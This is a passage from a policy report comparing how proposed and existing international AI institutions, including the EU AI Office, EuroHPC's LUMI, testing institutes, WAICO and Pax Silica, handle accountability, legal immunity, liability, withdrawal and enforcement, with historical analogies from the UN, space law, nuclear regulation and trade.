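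Two conditions helped. Every company knew that another accident anywhere could ruin the whole industry, and a government regulator backed the institute and could shut a station down, as it had done at Peach Bottom the year before. AI companies share the first condition to some extent, since a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring stricter laws for all of them. But they also compete hard for one another's customers, which most American power companies at the time did not.

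The second condition depends on where a model is sold. In Europe, the Commission could take a model off the market if its developer ignored the industry's standards and broke the AI Act by doing so. The American government's testing framework is voluntary, so a company there that disliked the new body's verdict could leave and release the model anyway.

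## Accountability and enforcement compared across the cases

An institution is accountable if it must explain its decisions to the people they affect and face consequences for them. Enforcement is what follows when a state or company breaks a rule. Of the eight cases, only the European AI Office can already fine an AI developer or take a model off the market.

| Case | Status in late 2026 | Who decides | Who can inspect what | Penalty for a breach | Who can challenge a decision |
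| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LUMI and the AI gigafactories | LUMI operating, gigafactories out to tender | The EU and participating states | EuroHPC and the paying states can check how operators use public computing time | Users lose access; operators may pay penalties or lose the contract | Bidders and operators, in the EU's courts |
| European Health Data Space | In force, but no access to data before 2029 | National access bodies | Access bodies can check what users do with the data and what they take out | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover; exclusion for up to five years | Applicants, users and patients, in national courts |
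| Frontier model built by mid-sized states | Proposed | Managers, under the supervision of member states | Left open | None in the Oxford plan; loss of shared computing and models in the Brookings plan | Left open |
| Advanced AI project led by the United States | Proposed | The United States, with five of the other eight founders for major decisions | The project can check other countries' training runs | Loss of profits and AI trade | Founders, by refusing their consent to major decisions |
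| Network of testing institutes | Operating | Each institute for itself | Public models, and others if the developer agrees | None | Nobody, because its results bind nobody |
| European AI Office | Powers in use since August 2026 | European Commission | Source code, weights and the computers that host a model | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; recall of the model | The developer, in the Court of Justice |
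| International inspectorate | Proposed | A board of states or national institutes | National regulators, data centres or models in training | Loss of AI trade or chips; a forced pause | Mostly left open |
| WAICO and the leaders' call | WAICO signed, with one ratification by 10 November; the call is only a request | WAICO's Council; nobody for the call | Nothing | None | WAICO members, in the Council |

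The proposals deal mainly with how an institution would make its members obey, and much less with how anyone could hold the institution accountable for its own mistakes.

### Suing an international organisation

International organisations usually have immunity from national courts. Without it, a judge in any member country could freeze an organisation's money or overturn its decisions. The United Nations has especially broad immunity, and nobody can sue it in a national court unless it agrees.

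Immunity can leave victims with no remedy. In October 2010 sewage from a camp of UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and about 10,000 people died. The treaty that gives the UN its immunity also requires it to offer another way to settle private claims, but in 2013 the UN refused to consider the victims' claim. They sued in New York, where they lost in January 2015 and again on appeal in August 2016. The UN apologised that December and announced a $400 million plan to help Haiti, but governments contributed only a small part of the money.

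Some courts have narrowed the immunity of other organisations. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1999 that judges should consider whether a claimant has a reasonable alternative way to pursue the claim. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that international organisations have only as much immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over commercial activities. Indian villagers had brought the case against the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to companies, over damage from a coal power station it had helped fund. The villagers still lost, because lower courts found that their case was mainly about conduct in India.

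The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who advise the UN, is working on this problem. One of its members, Oyarzabal (2026), points out that international organisations have far more disputes with private parties than with states or one another, and that immunity conflicts with those parties' right of access to justice. Fife (2026) reports in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* that the commission's drafting committee had agreed on 12 draft guidelines by May 2026. The guidelines would not be binding, so the founders of a new AI organisation would have to write a remedy into its treaty.

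The European cases avoid most of this problem because EuroHPC and the Commission answer to the EU's own courts. The network of testing institutes is not a legal entity, so a claimant would have to sue one of the institutes. A new treaty organisation, such as an inspectorate or a laboratory with CERN's legal form, would probably have immunity in its host country. Petropoulos and colleagues' version of CERN for AI might not, because it would be a Joint Undertaking under EU law.

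### Blame for a shared decision

The International Law Commission also wrote the main rules on when an organisation is responsible for breaking international law. Under these rules, set out in the United Nations' *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011), an organisation is responsible when its own conduct, normally that of its officials or agents, breaches one of its international obligations. The rules cover organisations that have their own legal personality and that states created by treaty or a similar instrument. WAICO should qualify once its agreement is in force, but the network of testing institutes does not.

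Member states of an organisation can be responsible if they knowingly helped it break the law, used it to escape their own obligations or accepted responsibility towards the victim. Belonging to the organisation or voting under its rules does not by itself make them responsible. These rules on responsibility are not a treaty, and Gulati (2024) reports criticism that they were based on too little practice.

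Suppose a council of 30 states votes 20 to 10 to release a model, and criminals use it to attack hospitals. Because the release was the organisation's act, the states would probably owe nothing, however they voted. The victims would also have to show that the release broke an international obligation, and no treaty yet defines when a model is too dangerous to release.

Member states can also avoid paying an organisation's debts. The International Tin Council, through which governments tried to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that the creditors could not make the member states pay.

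When courts divide the blame, victims may recover little. In July 1995 Dutch soldiers serving under the UN at Srebrenica, in Bosnia, sent away about 350 men who had taken refuge in their compound, and Bosnian Serb forces killed the men. The Dutch courts held that the UN was immune from suit. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands liable for 10% of the families' losses, because it estimated that the men would have had a 10% chance of surviving if allowed to stay.

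Overlapping institutions make this worse. The Carnegie Endowment warns that they let governments choose the forum that suits them and make it harder to hold governments to account. Kenya, for example, belongs to WAICO and the testing network and has signed the leaders' call. If it failed to report a serious AI incident, none of the three provides a way to penalise it, and the participants in each could reasonably assume that another would handle the matter.

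### One death, traced back to a shared computer

Suppose EuroHPC awards an Estonian company time on its half of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. The company trains a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency and lets anyone download it. A software firm in Nairobi adapts the model and sells it to a Kenyan hospital. The software ranks a woman with a blood infection as a low priority, and she dies.

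Her family's best chance is to sue the hospital and the Nairobi firm in Kenya. They would have to show that the delay killed her and that reasonable testing would have exposed the fault. Even if they won, a small firm without insurance might be unable to pay.

They could also sue the developer in Estonia, since EU law generally lets people sue a company in the country where it is based, wherever they live. The Estonian court would probably apply Kenyan law because the death happened in Kenya. The developer would argue that the Nairobi firm's changes caused the error. To answer this, the family's experts would need both versions of the model and the patient's records.

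A family in Ireland would be in a better position because the EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product. Gomes notes that companies deploying modified models are liable for them under the directive. It covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, but exempts open-source software supplied non-commercially.

The claim against the shared computer's operator is much weaker. CSC, which runs LUMI, is a company owned by the Finnish state and Finnish universities and has no immunity. But it supplied processor-hours and had no reason to examine the model. EuroHPC's experts judged the project's scientific and technical merits, not its safety in a Kenyan hospital. Anyone suing EuroHPC in the EU's courts would have to prove an unlawful act and a direct link to the death, and too many other people made decisions in between for the link to be direct. The eleven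 countries that own LUMI's other half had no part in this project.

Only another government, not the family, could bring a claim against Finland itself. Finland and Kenya both accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, with reservations. In 1949 the court held Albania responsible for mines in Albanian waters that killed British sailors, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. But Finland didn't know that the model was faulty, and no treaty sets out how carefully a state must supervise the users of a computer on its territory. Kenya would probably not think a case worth the trouble.

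Accountability therefore extends only to the Kenyan defendants and perhaps the Estonian developer. It would not extend as far if a joint laboratory with immunity had trained and released the model. The family could not sue the laboratory unless it waived its immunity, and Kenya could not take the laboratory to the International Court of Justice, which hears cases only between states.

Space law has a better rule. Under a 1972 convention, states that launch a satellite together, including any state that provides the launch site, are each liable for all the damage it does on the ground. A victim's government can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that state must then recover the others' shares. If an international organisation launched the satellite, the government claims from the organisation first and can claim from its members if it has not been paid after six months. Canada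 claimed C$6 million from the Soviet Union under the convention after a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite fell on Canadian territory in 1978, and received C$3 million. States that train a model together could accept the same rule, although damage would be harder to trace to a model than to a satellite.

### Why states stay out or leave

A state can enjoy the safety an agreement brings without accepting its burdens. Suppose ten states can each accept inspections, and each state that does so loses 3 units but makes all ten safer by 1 unit. If all ten accept, each gains 10 − 3 = 7. A state that leaves while the others stay avoids the loss of 3 and gives up only the 1 unit of safety it contributed, so it ends up with 9. Every state has the same reason to leave, and if they all do, each gains nothing.

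A penalty for leaving worth more than 2 units would make staying the better choice. A small state might lose that much if it lost its only large computer, but the United States would lose almost nothing because its companies have their own.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 overcame a similar problem. It required members to restrict trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Every country in the UN eventually joined. But unlike those chemicals, a frontier model is not a physical good that customs officers can stop, and companies have not developed substitutes for it, as they had for many of the chemicals.

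A penalty is also weak if a state can leave the agreement before the penalty applies. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its greenhouse gas target had to make up the excess later, plus 30%. In December 2011 Canada, which was far above its target, announced it would leave. Its environment minister said staying would have cost about C$14 billion.

The main problem with withdrawal from joint AI projects is that a state that has already received a copy of the finished model can keep using it after leaving. A state that leaves LUMI, by contrast, gives up its computing time. Members of a joint project could instead run the model on shared computers and use it over the internet, so that a state that left would lose access. This would also make members more dependent on whichever state hosted the computers.

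None of these designs can bind the United States or China without that country's consent. A coalition that includes neither country can inspect its own members' developers thoroughly and still miss most of the important models. Its best way to influence American and Chinese companies is to set conditions on what they sell to its members.

### Which threats would hurt whom

| Threat | Who holds it | Whom it can hurt | Main weakness |
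| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of shared compute | The owners of the pool | Small states, universities and firms with no alternative | Richer users can rent from a cloud company |
| Loss of market access | The EU and other large markets | Companies with many foreign customers | It may not reach models that a company uses only internally |
| Loss of chips | Mainly the United States, with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Anyone building new data centres | Installed chips keep working, and smugglers can supply others |
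| Public listing | Any auditor whom investors and customers trust | States that need foreign investment and companies that need a good reputation | Powerful states may avoid being listed or ignore it |

Market access is the only one of these forms of leverage that mid-sized states have much of and that can hurt a leading American developer. It would be stronger if more countries used it together. A company might delay a product in one mid-sized country to avoid an audit, but it would hesitate to delay it in 30.

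Cutting off chip supply could do more damage, but the United States has the most control over it. It can cut off China or its own allies, while no coalition of allies could easily cut off American companies. Withdrawing access to shared compute is the easiest penalty to apply, since it only requires closing an account. It works against users who break the rules, such as a laboratory that trains a forbidden model on a public machine, but would not hurt a company with its own data centres.

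The severity of a penalty also affects whether members will impose it. A fine can be small or large, but a trade ban on a major AI supplier would hurt the countries that imposed it, so they would look for reasons to avoid imposing one. A new agreement should therefore include milder measures that members would be willing to apply early, such as a public finding or a temporary loss of voting rights.

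### American chips and Pax Silica

Most of the public computers in these cases depend on American chip designers. LUMI uses AMD processors, while JUPITER and the Swiss machine that trained Apertus use Nvidia's. Brookings says Washington could respond to an independent coalition with new licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter rules in cloud contracts, pressure through military alliances, or trade measures on semiconductors.

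An existing computer would keep running after a cut-off, but it would soon become less important because world AI computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, if a pool held 3.5% of world capacity and could buy nothing for two years, its share would fall to about 0.3% (3.5 ÷ 3.3²).

Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, began with seven signatories in December 2025 and had 24, including the EU, by late June 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a way to make chip supplies more secure and Europe more technologically independent. The *Pax Silica Declaration* sets out shared aims on subjects ranging from energy and minerals to frontier models. Its signatories "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology,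 but it does not guarantee anyone chips. It has no inspections, penalties or terms for leaving.

EU governments disagreed about joining Pax Silica. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands strongly favoured it, while France and several others wanted to know how the group would work and whether it would limit Europe's freedom over export controls and foreign investment, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. The same article notes that the EU is also due to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips under its trade agreement with the United States, more than three times the maximum public funding for the gigafactories. The declaration is "not legally binding" and leaves the EU's regulatory autonomy intact, according to Paulic's *EU member states set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*.

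Because the declaration isn't binding, the Commission could sign it without the European Parliament's consent. A binding treaty on the same subjects would have required that consent, so Parliament has already lost control. Verfassungsblog accepts that this was legal but argues that leaving the group could still come to harm a country's interests. The group plans a $250 million minerals fund and a training programme with Stanford University, and a country that left might look like a less reliable partner when chips were scarce. These consequences are still speculative.

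Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists complaints that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. The United States has since tried to give it more substance. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology with nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom. The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

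The EU was not among those ten. Three days earlier, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) had reported that EU governments objected to vague definitions and risks to their regulatory autonomy. The Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands still expected to sign later that week, according to a Financial Times report cited in 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026).

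Pax Silica may make supplies safer from Chinese pressure, but it does not protect Europe from American pressure. Brookings suggests that mid-sized states keep a reserve of chips, buy from more suppliers and make sure they can move their work to other machines. It also points out that American companies need European optics and Korean memory chips. It advises against threatening to cut off these supplies, though the dependence gives both sides a reason for restraint.

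### The law where the machine stands

A shared computer, like shared data, is subject to the law of the country where it stands, even if foreigners paid for most of it. In an emergency, for example, Finland's parliament could change the rules on who may use LUMI. American law may also apply, because US export controls cover American chips after they leave the country. EuroHPC might therefore need the US government's permission to resell old processors to some buyers.

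States can agree to limit the host's powers. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes several ways to do this:

- Estonia's "digital embassy" in Luxembourg rests on a treaty of 2017. Monaco made a similar agreement in 2021.
- Bahrain passed a law that lets foreign law govern data in approved cloud centres. This is quicker than a treaty, but Bahrain's parliament could repeal it.
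- Saudi Arabia has drafted a law with three types of hub. In the most protected type, only the guest country's law would apply.

These arrangements protect governments' data, but they could weaken oversight. If host officials may not enter a data centre, they cannot check what someone is training there. A company could persuade a friendly government with few AI rules to sponsor its hub, and the host's regulator would have no authority inside. Any treaty of this kind should therefore specify which inspectors may enter and which records they may see.

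Li and Mueller advise governments to agree in advance on what happens if two countries' laws conflict or the host invokes emergency powers. The World Economic Forum adds that an agreement can protect guests' computing time when the host's demand surges. A small partner might need this protection most during a pandemic or cyberattack, when the host would want the whole machine.

### Building AI and auditing it

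An institution that builds AI has reasons to audit itself leniently. A failed test would delay its project, embarrass the officials who funded it and please its rivals. If it also audits those rivals, they will suspect it of using inspections to learn their methods or slow them down.

MacAskill's project would have this conflict of interest, because it would train the largest models while deciding who else could train above its limit. Europe may soon have a milder version. The Commission holds half the votes in EuroHPC, which may award free computing time for open frontier models. A training run at a large gigafactory could pass the AI Act's compute threshold within days. The Commission's AI Office would then have to regulate a model that the Commission had helped pay for.

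Nuclear power shows why it helps to separate regulation from promotion. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both until Congress split it up in 1974. Until after the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted the industry. The independent authority that replaced it in 2012 made power companies meet stricter standards, and in 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because there might be an active fault beneath the reactor.

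For AI, a separate auditor would have its own budget, staff and leadership, and nobody from the programme building the AI could overrule its findings. It would still need access to the builder's computers, and it might have to hire from the same small group of experts as the builder. Rules against staff moving directly between the two would reduce conflicts of interest but make recruitment harder.

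### Remedies that have worked elsewhere

Good exit terms specify what a departing member must pay, what it may keep and how long it can continue using the shared system. Britain put about £1.2 billion into Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, but after leaving the EU it lost access to Galileo's secure service for governments and got no refund. CERN has handled departures better, and it kept working throughout when Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. The World Economic Forum recommends that partners write down how they would move their data and software elsewhere, and practise the move. Practising would also show whether a threat to leave was credible.

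Dispute settlement has worked well when states could not block it. The World Trade Organization's judges decided hundreds of trade disputes after 1995, and a winning country could impose tariffs if the loser did not comply. But the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until the appeals body stopped working in December 2019. The EU, China and others have since set up a substitute that covers only its members. An AI agreement could avoid the same failure by letting judges stay in office until their successors are appointed.

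People outside governments also need somewhere to complain. Since 1993 the World Bank has had an Inspection Panel that investigates complaints from communities its projects may have harmed. The panel's findings can embarrass the bank's managers, but it can't award compensation. The International Finance Corporation has a similar watchdog, which criticised the corporation's handling of the Indian power station before the villagers went to court. A joint AI laboratory could copy this system and add a compensation fund, since a published apology would do little to help people like the family in Nairobi.

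Publishing findings has had mixed results. Many governments change their laws in response to the money-laundering lists, but the lists have had little effect on North Korea. In 2020 investigators from the chemical weapons inspectorate publicly blamed Syria's air force for attacks with sarin and chlorine. Member states suspended Syria's voting rights a year later, but the government kept denying the attacks and withholding information about its stockpile. Publication will probably work best on AI companies whose customers can switch to a competitor.

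Continuous assurance means checking all the time rather than once a year. For shared data centres, the World Economic Forum proposes constant monitoring, independent audits and a joint commission that regularly reviews the results. The preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has done something similar for decades, using hundreds of stations to monitor the ground, sea and air for explosions. The stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, although the treaty has never come into force. Every government could see the evidence within hours, but governments still had to agree on how to respond.
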